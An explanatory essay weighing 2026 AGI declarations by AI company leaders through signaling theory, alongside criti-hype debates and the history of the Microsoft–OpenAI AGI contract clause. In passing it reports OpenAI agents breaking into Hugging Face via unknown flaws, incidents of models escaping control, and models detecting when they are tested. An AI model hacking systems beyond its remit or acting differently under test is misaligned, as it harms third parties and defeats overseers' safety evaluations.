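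Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* points out that neither the announcement nor the accompanying safety document included a score on GDPval, OpenAI's own test of economically valuable tasks. GDPval covers 44 occupations and is probably the closest thing the company has to a test of the Charter's definition, so it was an odd result to leave out on the day the company's president talked about AGI. The omission doesn't show that Astra did badly, and GDPval covers only single tasks, not whole jobs.

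The launch materials made no formal claim of AGI. At a briefing for reporters, however, Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He argued that the models were solving 100-year-old mathematical problems and that people could also use them to speed up the economy and improve their own lives. This was about as close as he came to a definition, and it combines the difficulty of the problems with the breadth of the uses. He left the judgement to the reader, then added, "For me personally, I do think we're there."

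When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, Brockman answered neither yes nor no. He said the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quoting The New Stack). Altman had used the word "spiritual" earlier in the year to take back a claim about AGI, but Brockman used it while making one, and he ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era."

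No outside body had confirmed the claim. Brockman mentioned the US government's review of Astra, but Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* that such reviews are voluntary and don't amount to official clearance. Altman was more restrained than Brockman that day. In Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026), he said the models were "getting superhuman in many of their capabilities" and that "we are just sailing in unknown waters".

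Days later, in September, Huang posted that "AGI has arrived". He cited four years of progress in OpenAI's models and congratulated the company. According to Free Press Journal, he also wrote that Astra had trained on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell systems, and that another 400,000 Nvidia GPUs would come online. Part of the post could have served as an advertisement for Nvidia. It was the second time in six months that Huang had said AGI had arrived, though in July he had dismissed the singularity.

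### How people responded

Toby Walsh told Information Age that he would "be amazed if it really has matched all human cognitive capabilities". Matching all of them is a much higher standard than Brockman's, and Brockman hadn't said that Astra met it.

Rebecca Johnson objected that the hype moved "far too quickly" from results on particular tests to an AGI era. She also questioned OpenAI's phrase "generally smarter than humans", asking which humans, at what, and with which tools. These are good questions. But if the lack of a stable definition prevents anyone from showing that Astra is AGI, it also prevents anyone from ruling it out, so her argument supports withholding judgement better than it supports denying that Astra is AGI.

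Ben Goertzel had at least used the model. He complained to Musser that it did only what he could do himself, though faster, but that doesn't help much in deciding whether it was AGI. A calculator also does only what a patient person could do by hand, yet a system that could do everything Goertzel can, only faster, would surely be AGI. His complaint that the model lacked creativity was stronger.

Some people thought the announcement was late. Blaise Agüera y Arcas still dated AGI to the arrival of language models. In *Winter Garden*, the novelist Robin Sloan also thinks AGI arrived years ago, before ChatGPT. Sloan imagines going back to the OpenAI researchers who had just published an early paper on language models, a few months before half of them left to start Anthropic, and showing them the big models of 2026. Sloan has no doubt they would say they had built AGI.

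They might well have said so, but Douglas Hofstadter would once have said the same of a program that could beat anyone at chess. The experiment shows how far AI has exceeded what people expected, though they might have changed their minds after using it for a month.

Several writers paid more attention to the speaker than to the model. Gizmodo suggested that Altman found the term AGI useless when he needed to play down competitors' progress, and useful again once OpenAI had something to promote. Siegler summed up Brockman's position as "yes-ish" and was disappointed that OpenAI had been so flippant. He predicted that every headline would be "Welcome to the AGI era", however carefully Brockman had phrased the rest, and Axios did use those words in its headline.

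TechSpot noted that Astra trailed several of Anthropic's Claude models on some measures. If Astra is AGI, those models would seem to be AGI too. These results weaken Brockman's suggestion that people might one day date AGI to "this model", which depends on Astra standing out from its rivals.

### Altman on scientists, November 2026

On 2 November Altman told an energy conference in Abu Dhabi that at the start of the year AI "was mostly not as smart as our smartest scientists", but "now it's mostly smarter than them". He added that it could do "a lot of parts" of many white-collar jobs, according to The National's *'No room for debate' over human control of AI, says Sam Altman* (2026). He didn't call this AGI in the reported remarks, but most definitions of AGI require less than being smarter than the best scientists.

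He was also among customers. Daily Sabah's *AI models smarter than brightest scientists* reports that at the event OpenAI announced partnerships with Abu Dhabi's state oil company and the technology group G42.

Dir.bg's *Сам Алтман твърди, че изкуственият интелект вече е по-умен от най-добрите учени* ("Sam Altman claims that artificial intelligence is already smarter than the best scientists"), a Bulgarian report, complained that Altman offered no concrete evidence and recalled the mockery of GPT-5's "PhD-level intelligence". That is a little unfair, because he told the audience that OpenAI had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems by running 10,000 AI agents for about four days. These problems are among the hardest in mathematics, and few scientists have done anything comparable.

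This evidence is about mathematics, but Altman's claim was about scientists, and a good scientist also decides which questions are worth asking and works out why an experiment failed. OpenAI itself reported that autumn that people still set its research priorities. "Mostly smarter" could also mean two very different things: smarter at most of what scientists do, or smarter than most of the top scientists.

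Mathematicians had a separate complaint about how OpenAI presents its results. The company had published hundreds of solutions to other problems, and 24tv.ua's *Сем Альтман переконаний, що штучний інтелект перевершив найрозумніших учених світу* reports that prominent researchers objected that it had in effect made them check the material for free. The proofs seemed technically correct but were so hard to follow that understanding them might take years. So the results hadn't won everyone over even in mathematics, where Altman's evidence was best.

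On 5 December, the forecast he gave TIME had less than four weeks left to come true. The forecast was about an internal system, so it could come true without anyone outside OpenAI knowing.

### Choosing a definition and leaving a way out

Huang took Fridman's definition and read it as generously as he could. Altman once referred to a traditional understanding of AGI, and another time said that nobody had defined it. Brockman relied on a feeling about a fuzzy concept. OpenAI's Charter defines AGI, but neither Altman nor Brockman publicly worked through that definition to show that a system met it.

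Most of the claims also left room to back down. The company in Huang's claim didn't have to last, and Altman's statement turned out to be spiritual rather than literal. Brockman gave a personal opinion about what people might say in a couple of years, so he can point to the word "might" if Astra looks ordinary by 2028 and still have been among the first to call it a turning point if it looks like one.

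Qualifications like these may be honest, because the term "AGI" is vague. Someone who thought Astra was probably AGI might say almost exactly what Brockman said, but so might someone who wanted publicity without having to defend the claim. By contrast, a single leaked model could have disproved Altman's denial in January 2025.

The critics also chose their own definitions. Walsh requires AI to match all human cognitive capabilities, which would put AGI a long way off. But his prediction about what an eight-year-old can do that Astra can't is at least testable.

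## Why a developer's own declaration is weak evidence

When Greg Brockman told reporters that he thought AGI had arrived, he knew far more about OpenAI's systems than they did. OpenAI also stood to gain if they believed him. Economists have studied this kind of situation since the 1970s, and one of their main conclusions is that a statement is informative only if the speaker would be less likely to make it when it is false.

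### When talk is informative

A statement is cheap talk if the speaker faces no extra penalty when it is false. Cheap talk can still be informative when the speaker has no reason to lie. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives the example of a company that could hire Sally for either of two jobs. One needs high ability, and an able person would get bored in the other and do it badly. Only Sally knows how able she is. If she would also be happier in the job that suits her, she has no reason to lie, so the company can ask her.

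But if the demanding job pays better and nobody can easily monitor how well she does it, Sally will want it whatever her ability. She will say she is able either way, so the company learns nothing from her claim. *Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) gives the general rule that cheap talk can't influence a listener if every kind of speaker wants the same response. A company that wants people to believe it has AGI, whether or not it does, is in the same position as Sally here.

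Many speakers want to exaggerate only a little. Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* that they can still convey some information by being vague. Suppose an AI system's capability is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and a company always wants the public to think its system is 10 points better than it is. The public couldn't trust precise scores, because a company at 50 would claim 60, the public would learn to subtract 10, the company would then claim 70, and so on.

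Suppose companies use only two descriptions, "modest" and "advanced", and the public takes them to mean 15 and 65. A company at 20 would like people to believe 30. "Modest" is 15 points below that and "advanced" is 35 points above it, so the company truthfully says "modest". The dividing line is at 30, because a company there would like people to believe 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65. If companies wanted to exaggerate by 25 points or more, the public would learn nothing from either description.

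Brockman's vague phrase about an "AGI era" could carry some information, but only if OpenAI would mind people greatly overestimating its system. A company that depends on repeat customers might mind, because disappointed customers leave, but one that is about to sell shares has less reason to.

Farrell and Rabin note that people seem to lie less than this theory predicts, so the theory probably understates how reliable talk is. They also say that listeners usually start from the ordinary meaning of the words, then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it.

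### When actions are informative

A costly signal is an action that would be too expensive to take if the claim behind it were false. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) uses education as its main example. Suppose able workers are worth 2 to an employer and less able workers are worth 1, but employers can't tell them apart. Each unit of education costs a less able worker 1, in money and effort, and an able worker 0.5. Employers offer a wage of 2 to anyone with 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. Those 1.5 units cost an able worker 0.75, which is less than the extra wage of 1, but would cost a less able worker 1.5. Only the able workers study, so employers can trust the qualification even if nobody learned anything useful.

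An expensive signal isn't necessarily informative. If education cost everyone the same, more and less able workers would make the same choice, and employers would learn nothing from it. Similarly, a lavish product launch is poor evidence of AGI, because a rich company can afford one whether or not it has built AGI.

A guarantee would be better evidence than a declaration. For example, a company could promise to compensate every employer whose office staff its system failed to match. That promise would be fairly cheap for a company with AGI and ruinous for one without it. Brockman and Jensen Huang offered no comparable guarantee with their declarations.

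A company can also demonstrate what its system does. Sobel gives the example of a pianist, who can prove by playing that she has at least a certain level of skill, but can't prove that she isn't capable of better. If demonstrations are free, the best pianists will play, then the next best will play to avoid being mistaken for someone worse, and listeners will become suspicious of anyone who refuses. By this reasoning, the fact that OpenAI launched Astra without a score on GDPval, the company's own test of economically valuable tasks, is a reason to suspect that the score was unimpressive, although OpenAI may have had another motive.

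### How far a declaration should change someone's mind

Suppose, to use made-up figures, that a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that a company has AGI. The company would be 90% likely to declare AGI if it had it, and 60% likely if it didn't, because it would benefit from the publicity either way.

In 100 cases like this, 20 companies would have AGI and 18 of them would say so. Of the 80 companies without AGI, 48 would also claim to have it. Only 18 of the 66 declarations would be true, so a declaration should raise a listener's estimate of the probability that the company has AGI from 20% to about 27%.

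The important number is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. In this case it is 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5. The listener multiplies the odds of AGI by this ratio:

(0.20 ÷ 0.80) × 1.5 = 0.375

Odds of 0.375 are a probability of 0.375 ÷ 1.375, or about 27%.

Now suppose the company makes a different statement, which it would make with probability 0.5 if it had AGI and 0.05 if it didn't. The likelihood ratio is 10, so the estimate rises from 20% to about 71%. A company with AGI is less likely to make this statement than the first one, but the statement is much better evidence because a company without AGI would hardly ever make it. The guarantee to employers might be such a statement.

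With the first set of figures, silence is more informative than a declaration. The company would stay silent in 2 of the 20 true cases and 32 of the 80 false ones, so a listener who hears no declaration should lower their estimate from 20% to about 6%. By the same reasoning, people probably learned more from Sam Altman's denial in January 2025 that OpenAI had built AGI than from his later hints that it had.

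Nobody knows how likely a speaker is to announce AGI when it has arrived, or when it hasn't, but the speaker's record gives some idea. In March 2026 Huang said that AGI was here, using a definition that a short-lived app could satisfy. When he said it again in September, listeners had good reason to think he might have said it whatever Astra could do.

### Why several declarations add little

If three companies declare AGI independently, the listener can multiply the three likelihood ratios. Three ratios of 1.5 multiply to about 3.4, which raises the listener's estimate from 20% to 46%.

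But AI companies have similar incentives and react to each other. Suppose that once one company has declared AGI, a second would follow with probability 0.95 if the claim were true and 0.9 if it were false. The second declaration then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.06 and raises the estimate from 27% to 28%. Huang's September post was much like this second declaration, because he was praising OpenAI's model and not reporting a separate test.

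Warnings can be correlated too. When Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow down in September, Altman and Elon Musk supported him within a day. A Swedish columnist, in Dagens PS's *Domedagen är AI-branschens bästa säljargument* ("Doomsday is the AI industry's best sales argument"), found it suspicious that three such quarrelsome rivals had agreed so fast. Their quick agreement is a good reason not to count them as three independent witnesses, but not a good reason to think they were wrong, since they may all have seen the same alarming evidence.

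Hearing from several speakers can help. *Cheap Talk*, a lecture by Wolitzky (2024), describes a listener who consults two experts and responds to any disagreement in a way that is bad for both. Each expert then has a reason to tell the truth if the other does. This is much less useful if the experts can agree on a story beforehand and both profit from it. A rival's admission that OpenAI had AGI and the rival did not would be stronger evidence than the rival's announcement that it had AGI too.

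### What a company can gain and lose

A company that persuades people it has AGI could raise a great deal of money. Reuters reported in September that Anthropic might raise up to $100 billion by selling shares at a valuation of about $2 trillion (Hindustan Times, *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*). That valuation would be about twice its previous one. The company lost $8 billion on its operations in 2025 and planned to spend $518 billion on data centres and chips (Los Angeles Times, *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing*, 2026). Investors would need to believe that AI would become far more valuable than it was in 2025.

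AGI also makes a good sales pitch. Judge points out in *Las advertencias interesadas de las empresas de IA* ("The self-interested warnings of AI companies") that software which helps people write emails competes for a company's IT budget, while a system that replaces workers competes for its payroll, which is usually much larger. A reputation for being close to AGI probably also helps with recruitment. Anthropic's draft prospectus listed expensive talent among the things its limited funds had to cover.

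A company that boasts about its system could also face regulation, lawsuits and ridicule. In November OpenAI proposed that companies should have to prove their safeguards were sufficient before passing successive thresholds of capability, The Free Press Journal reports. If governments adopted such rules, a boast that attracted investors might also bring new obligations. Anthropic told investors that people could sue it over harm from its models, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. OpenAI was ridiculed after it described GPT-5 as having PhD-level intelligence. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic listed Amodei's reputation among the risks to its business.

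How much a company stands to gain or lose by announcing AGI matters less to a listener than whether those gains and losses depend on the claim being true. Investors will pay more if they believe a false claim, and regulators may react to a false claim too. Only a penalty for being wrong would discourage a company without AGI more than a company with it. But there can be no penalty until critics show that the claim was wrong, and they can hardly do that when it is a personal opinion about a vaguely defined concept. By contrast, if Anthropic had falsely announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, mathematicians would have exposed the error within days.

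Where a developer declares AGI also matters. US investors can sue over important false statements in a share prospectus, so declaring AGI there would be riskier than declaring it on a podcast. Neither Brockman nor Huang made the claim in a prospectus.

### Warnings that double as advertising

A company can also make its technology seem powerful by warning that it is dangerous. Lee Vinsel, who studies science and technology at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a technology's advertised powers but presents them as a threat. He was mostly criticising academics and journalists who repeated companies' hype while attacking it, but by 2026 writers were using the word against the companies themselves.

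Serazio (2026), a professor of communication at Boston College, thinks a technology that could wipe out civilisation sounds as though it could easily handle work emails. *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* accepts that the risks may be real and that people may advertise the technology without meaning to.

The usual precedent is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI refused to release in full in February 2019 because people might use it to write fake news, impersonate others or produce spam. Amodei, then at OpenAI, co-wrote the company's post about the decision, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), which ended with a hiring notice. In the post, OpenAI said it wasn't sure the decision was right and admitted that other researchers could reproduce the model.

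OpenAI then released larger and larger versions, starting with one 8% of the full size, according to MIT Technology Review. By its follow-up report later that year, it had found no malicious use of the released versions and knew of five other groups that had replicated the full model, according to *How to Share Dangerous AI*. The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson writes in The Straits Times' *AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing* that the full release only made people more curious about OpenAI's work.

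OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 was less extreme than people often remember. The post didn't mention extinction or claim that GPT-2 was close to AGI, and later models did make fake text and spam much cheaper to produce. But OpenAI gave up little revenue by holding GPT-2 back, because it had no commercial products at the time. The decision is therefore weak evidence either way about whether OpenAI was sincere.

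The same argument arose again in April 2026, when Anthropic said its Mythos model was too good at finding security flaws for general release. Only a few vetted companies, including Apple and Amazon, could use it. Altman called this "fear-based marketing", but OpenAI soon restricted access to its own security tool, as Fast Company reported. Olson also suspected marketing, but conceded that the warning was hard to judge without access to the model.

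By late July there was better evidence, because the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had exploited previously unknown software flaws. This shows that the kind of ability Anthropic had warned about is real, though it doesn't confirm every claim about Mythos, since the agents weren't Anthropic's models.

In September the warnings became much more extreme. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that AI developers sincerely thought their technology might wipe out humanity before 2030. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at the company, put the chance that AI would kill everyone within ten years at more than 10%. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, written for the campaign group Pull the Plug, Jones (2026) called these warnings criti-hype and complained that neither man had provided evidence.

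Jones still calls the existential threat "very real", and worries that constant exaggeration makes it harder for people to recognise it. He is right that a round number without a calculation behind it is only an opinion. But if a company is advertising whether it calls its model safe or dangerous, dismissing its claims as advertising doesn't help anyone work out which is true.

### What the companies did

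If the warnings were only marketing, you would expect companies to issue them when they had something to sell, without giving up anything as a result. The events of June 2026 fit this well. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*, points out that OpenAI and Anthropic both called for a global slowdown, released new flagship models and filed to sell shares within the same fortnight.

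However, a sincere company might also carry on as before. It could want everyone to slow down but think that stopping alone would only let a less careful rival take the lead. OpenAI makes this argument when it asks for shared standards. A listener therefore can't learn much about whether a company is sincere from its decision to carry on.

Anthropic's share filing is also hard to interpret. Of its 335 pages, 93 describe risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the risk section has 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. But the quantum computing company Quantinuum used 50,400 words, so a company can have a long risk section without having a technology that might threaten humanity. Investors usually sue over risks that a company left out, so its lawyers have a reason to include everything.

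Some admissions in Anthropic's draft prospectus would be odd things to advertise. The company conceded that its models may detect when it is testing them, which greatly limits its ability to judge whether they are safe. That might impress someone who thinks only a clever model could detect a test, but it would worry a business customer who wants a reliable model.

OpenAI's actions in September fit the marketing explanation less well. The company says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models that month to work on safety and security, at "a real competitive cost". At the end of the month it held back a new model that had done badly in safety tests, and Altman signalled that it wouldn't go ahead with its share listing, according to the Los Angeles Times. Outsiders have to take OpenAI's word for how much the pause set it back, but they can see that it hasn't released the model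 or listed its shares.

Judge gives one reason to be careful even about this. Investors worry about how much cash these companies are spending, and concern about existential risk gives the companies a respectable reason to spend less. An industry-wide slowdown could therefore help a company's finances, though this applies less to a company that pauses while its rivals keep going.

### What a withheld model shows

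It seems natural to treat a withheld model as a costly signal, because the company gives up revenue. Whether it really is one depends on what the company would have earned. In this made-up example, a company gets publicity worth 3 if it announces that a model is too dangerous to release, and harm from a dangerous model would cost it 12:

| Model | Result of releasing it | Result of withholding it | Better choice |
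|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful and safe | 10 | 3 | Release |
| Powerful and dangerous | 10 − 12 = −2 | 3 | Withhold |
| Weak and safe | 1 | 3 | Withhold |

Someone who hears only that a company has withheld a model can't tell whether the model is dangerous or just not worth much. A company would lose too much by withholding a powerful, safe model, but very little by withholding a weak one that few people would have paid for.

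Under Spence's condition, an action is a good signal of ability if people with more ability give up less by taking it. But a company with a poor model gives up less revenue by withholding it than a company with a good one. So withholding a model can be decent evidence that a company fears it only if listeners already know that customers would pay a lot for it.

Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos was stronger evidence of a model's ability than OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2. GPT-2 sometimes wrote about fires burning under water, and OpenAI needed a few attempts to get a good sample. Anthropic had a large business in 2026 and could have sold Mythos widely. It also let outside companies use the model, and they could have contradicted a false account of what it did. The restriction was still partly a way of selling Mythos, since Anthropic was choosing its customers rather than refusing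 to sell it.

A developer can convincingly warn that a model is dangerous without showing that it is AGI. For example, a model that can break into almost any computer may be too dangerous to release but still unable to run a small shop.

### What a resignation shows

An employee who resigns gives up a salary and perhaps a career. 凤凰网's *AI公司频频警告人类末日，真担忧还是另一种炫技？* (2026) ("AI companies keep warning of doomsday: real worry or another way of showing off?") reports a discussion among TechCrunch editors. Anthony Ha thought that Hubinger's 10% was subjective, but that Coxon was different from executives who talk about risk because he had given up his job over his view. Kirsten Korosec argued that stories of models escaping control display the models' capability, even if nobody intended that. Sean O'Kane replied that the recent incidents suggested the companies didn't fully understand what their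 models were doing, and didn't look like polished publicity.

O'Kane is probably right about the incidents. A company that wanted to show off its agents' hacking skills could have arranged a demonstration with a willing partner instead of attacking another company and having to explain itself.

Coxon's resignation is good evidence that he meant what he wrote, though its strength depends on how much he sacrificed. Someone who has already earned valuable shares can leave more comfortably than someone who hasn't. The popularity of what he wrote doesn't show that anyone arranged it, although the Dagens PS columnist hinted at something more organised because a little-used account had received 140 million views.

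An employee who resigns in alarm can be sincere and still be wrong. Among thousands of employees at several AI companies, a few would probably resign this way even if the danger were small, and the public would hear about them but not about the colleagues who stayed. Resignations would be stronger evidence if a large share of the people with access to the same system left, or if those who left described something specific that others could check.

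### A self-interested claim can still be true

None of this shows that Brockman was wrong. A likelihood ratio of 1.5 is small, but it is above 1, so a listener should still become slightly more confident that AGI has arrived after hearing the declaration. The declaration would count as evidence against AGI only if a company were more likely to make it when it didn't have AGI than when it did. It is a mistake to treat a company's interest in a claim as proof that the claim is false, just as it is a mistake to simply believe the company.

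People may also have evidence besides the declaration. Someone who had used Astra for a month and thought there was an 80% chance that it was AGI should move to about 86% after hearing the same declaration, with most of that confidence coming from using the model. They could agree completely with a sceptic who started at 20% about how far to trust Brockman and still disagree about whether Astra is AGI.

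A company's claims are harder for outsiders to check when the model is unreleased. The company's staff have seen the model's results and failures, and they may have excellent reasons for what they say. But if OpenAI had a secret system that met every reasonable definition of AGI, Altman might announce it in the same words he would use to promote a lesser one.

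## The Microsoft–OpenAI contract that depended on AGI

Between 2019 and April 2026, a declaration of AGI could have cost Microsoft a lot of money. Microsoft had invested heavily in OpenAI and sold OpenAI's technology, but their contract gave Microsoft fewer rights once AGI arrived. The two companies therefore needed a way to decide when it had arrived, and they tried several.

### A licence that stopped short of AGI

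Microsoft made its first investment, of $1 billion, in July 2019. OpenAI (2019) said it would pay for computing power by licensing some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. Greg Brockman, who wrote the announcement, described AGI as a system that could master a field to the level of a world expert, and more fields than any one person. The Charter defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work, so OpenAI had two public descriptions of AGI when the partnership began.

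Excluding AGI from the deal suited a nonprofit that had promised to make AGI benefit everyone. Brockman told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI sold licences to fund its work on AGI, and that it would refuse any licence that went against its mission. Microsoft could make money from the technology that came before AGI, but AGI would stay under the nonprofit's control. In 2020 Microsoft obtained exclusive rights to OpenAI's models, and OpenAI said this licence would expire once it achieved AGI, according to Fortune (2024).

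OpenAI's board decided when AGI had been reached. VentureBeat reported that the board's six members would apply the definition in OpenAI's Charter, and that anything they judged to be AGI would fall outside Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms. Siegler later called this "a huge conflict of interest", because OpenAI could take its best technology back from Microsoft by deciding that it was good enough to count as AGI.

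The board also had a reason not to declare AGI. OpenAI depended on Microsoft's money and computers, and a declaration would have antagonised Microsoft.

### Elon Musk asks a court to decide

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later fell out with it, tried to have a court make the decision instead of the board. In February 2024 he sued in San Francisco, asking the court to rule that GPT-4 was AGI and that Microsoft's licence therefore didn't cover it (Musk, 2024, *Complaint*). He asked for the same ruling on Q*, an unreleased OpenAI system known mainly from press reports.

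Musk's evidence included GPT-4's exam results. The model had scored in the 90th percentile on the bar exam and the 99th on the verbal part of a graduate admissions test, and it got 77% on an exam for sommeliers. He also quoted Microsoft's own researchers, who had written that GPT-4 "could reasonably be viewed as an early (yet still incomplete) version" of AGI.

Although that quotation was awkward for Microsoft, the word "incomplete" was a problem for Musk's claim. Exams also show little about memory or the ability to work without supervision. Hendrycks and colleagues later gave GPT-4 only 27 points out of 100. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, who think breadth is enough for AGI, would have agreed with Musk about GPT-4, but his claim was weak under the Charter's definition, which requires a "highly autonomous" system.

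Musk made a better argument about incentives, which didn't depend on GPT-4 being AGI. OpenAI's board had fired Sam Altman in November 2023 and taken him back within days, and most of its members had then left. Musk alleged that Altman and Microsoft had chosen the replacements, who would have "every reason to delay" a finding of AGI, so that it would "always be a day away". Musk was not neutral, since he had a competing AI company.

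OpenAI called the lawsuit "frivolous" and "incoherent" (Fortune, 2024). Musk withdrew it a day before a hearing on whether to dismiss it (Tom's Hardware, *Elon Musk drops lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*). He filed a new one in federal court that August. Fletcher and Khan note that the new complaint made the same claim about two later versions of GPT-4.

In 2025 a judge rejected the argument that Musk's emails with OpenAI's founders amounted to an express contract, but let him pursue claims of fraud and implied contract (Courthouse News, *Judge tosses most of Elon Musk’s OpenAI suit, but fraud claims remain*, 2025). The case went to trial in spring 2026. After two hours of deliberation, an advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted its verdict (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that his claim against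 Microsoft also failed. Because the verdict was about when Musk sued, it did not decide whether GPT-4 was AGI.

### The $100 billion definition

In December 2024 The Information, a technology news site, revealed that Microsoft and OpenAI had made another, unpublished agreement in 2023. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes the key passage. OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems with "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" that its earliest investors could receive, which was about $100 billion.

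The contract seems to have kept the Charter's standard as well. According to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, a system had to outperform people at most commercially valuable work and also meet the profit condition, so one that satisfied every scientific definition of AGI would not have counted if it couldn't make enough money.

The $100 billion condition is absurd as a measure of intelligence, but it makes sense as a contract term. OpenAI had capped what its early investors could earn, and $100 billion was the total of those capped returns. The condition meant that OpenAI couldn't withhold AGI from its investors until it could pay them everything they were entitled to. In 2023 the financial columnist Matt Levine had imagined OpenAI building a superintelligence, handing its investors a cheque for their capped return and saying "bye". The agreement would have allowed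 something similar, provided OpenAI had the money to pay them.

The new condition made AGI much harder to declare, which favoured Microsoft. OpenAI projected revenue of $4 billion for 2024, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft-OpenAI Deal Defines AGI as $100 Billion Profit Milestone*. At that rate, OpenAI would have needed 25 years to make $100 billion in profit, even with no costs. But it was losing money and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029.

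But a system could be able to generate $100 billion before it had earned that much. OpenAI could have built a system that did most office work and used a forecast to argue that it already had this ability, and Microsoft could have disputed the forecast. Fletcher and Khan also ask how anyone would work out which profits came from AGI, and suspect that the threshold mostly gave Microsoft perhaps ten years to benefit. They think a threshold like this may reward companies for postponing AGI or staying vague about it.

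### Too early or too late

By mid-2025 the companies were arguing about the clause. According to a summary on the news site OODA Loop, Altman and other OpenAI executives believed they were close to being able to declare AGI, while Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was sceptical and Microsoft wanted to remove the clause. Nadella had said in February that for a company to award itself an AGI milestone was "nonsensical benchmark hacking", according to Slashdot's *What is AGI?*.

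OpenAI's executives thought they were close, which is puzzling if they still needed $100 billion in profit. They may have relied on the word "ability", or on other terms of the contract. Slashdot describes the profit threshold as "one definition" that the companies had reportedly agreed on, and the companies never published the contract's full text.

Windows Central reported that Microsoft was afraid OpenAI would declare AGI prematurely. Microsoft could have sued, arguing that OpenAI had acted in bad faith, but the case might have taken years. Musk, by contrast, had been afraid that OpenAI would never declare AGI. Both fears were reasonable, because OpenAI's incentives depended on how much it needed Microsoft rather than on what its models could do. While Microsoft was paying for most of its computing, OpenAI had good reason to wait. Once other companies were willing to supply money and computers,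 it had more to gain from escaping the contract.

The contract also gave OpenAI a reason to be careful about how it described its progress. In July 2024 the company introduced a scale with five levels: chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators, and systems that can do the work of a whole organisation. The Decoder matched the Charter's definition of AGI to the fifth level and reported that managers had told staff the company was about to reach the second. If OpenAI had declared AGI a year later, Microsoft could have used the scale to argue that the declaration was several levels too early. OpenAI could have replied that the scale doesn't specify where AGI begins. Fortune (2024) raised the possibility that it begins at level four, when AI helps to invent something like a cure for cancer.

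### An expert panel with no published members

The companies settled their differences in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a more conventional for-profit company. OpenAI (2025) announced that it would still be the one to declare AGI, but that an "independent expert panel" would have to verify any declaration.

Microsoft now had less to lose from a declaration of AGI. It kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, even if they were AGI. It could also try to build AGI itself, which, according to The Decoder, the previous agreement had prevented until 2030. But its exclusive rights would last only until AGI. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end then or in 2030, whichever came first.

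Microsoft also received a stake of about 27% in OpenAI, which gave it some interest in OpenAI's success after AGI. If verification had saved OpenAI $1 billion in payments to Microsoft, Microsoft would have lost that income, but its stake would have gained perhaps $270 million in value, leaving it about $730 million worse off. Microsoft therefore still had a reason to want a strict panel, and OpenAI had a reason to want a lenient one.

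TechRadar's *Microsoft says ‘once AGI is declared by OpenAI’ it will be verified* said the agreement turned AGI into a "formal, technical milestone". But The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* pointed out that the companies hadn't said who would be on the panel, what criteria it would use or even what AGI meant. TechRadar also asked who would choose the members. The announcement didn't specify what evidence the panel would see, whether it had to be unanimous, or whether OpenAI could try again if the panel rejected its claim.

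The choice of panel members could have decided the result. People like Eddy Keming Chen and his colleagues, who think current language models already have general intelligence, would probably have approved a declaration that people like Toby Walsh would have rejected. Both panels could have been expert and independent of the two companies. A published definition would have reduced this problem, but Altman and Nadella made it clear in a joint podcast that they didn't share one.

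Even so, the panel was better than leaving the decision to OpenAI's board. If the panel had been competent and had seen the unreleased models, its approval would have been much better evidence than OpenAI's word. However, nothing in the announcement allowed the panel to act before OpenAI declared AGI, so if OpenAI had built it and kept quiet, the panel would have had nothing to verify.

In February 2026 OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon, one of Microsoft's main rivals in cloud computing. In a joint statement the same day, OpenAI and Microsoft said that the "contractual definition of AGI" and the process for determining whether OpenAI had achieved it were unchanged (OpenAI, 2026). They still didn't publish the definition, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it included the $100 billion condition.

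These terms were in force when Altman took back his remark to Forbes about having "basically" built AGI. Taken literally, the remark could have been the first step towards ending payments to Microsoft. That would have been a good reason to retract it, though he may have thought he had exaggerated.

### Dates in place of AGI

On 27 April 2026 the companies changed the contract again. Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI's payments would now continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". The table compares the main terms with those of October:

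| | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032 | Through 2032 |
| Exclusivity of the licence | Until AGI | None |

Willison and analysts at Directions on Microsoft (2026) concluded that the AGI clause was dead. Willison's history of the clause records no declaration of AGI under it.

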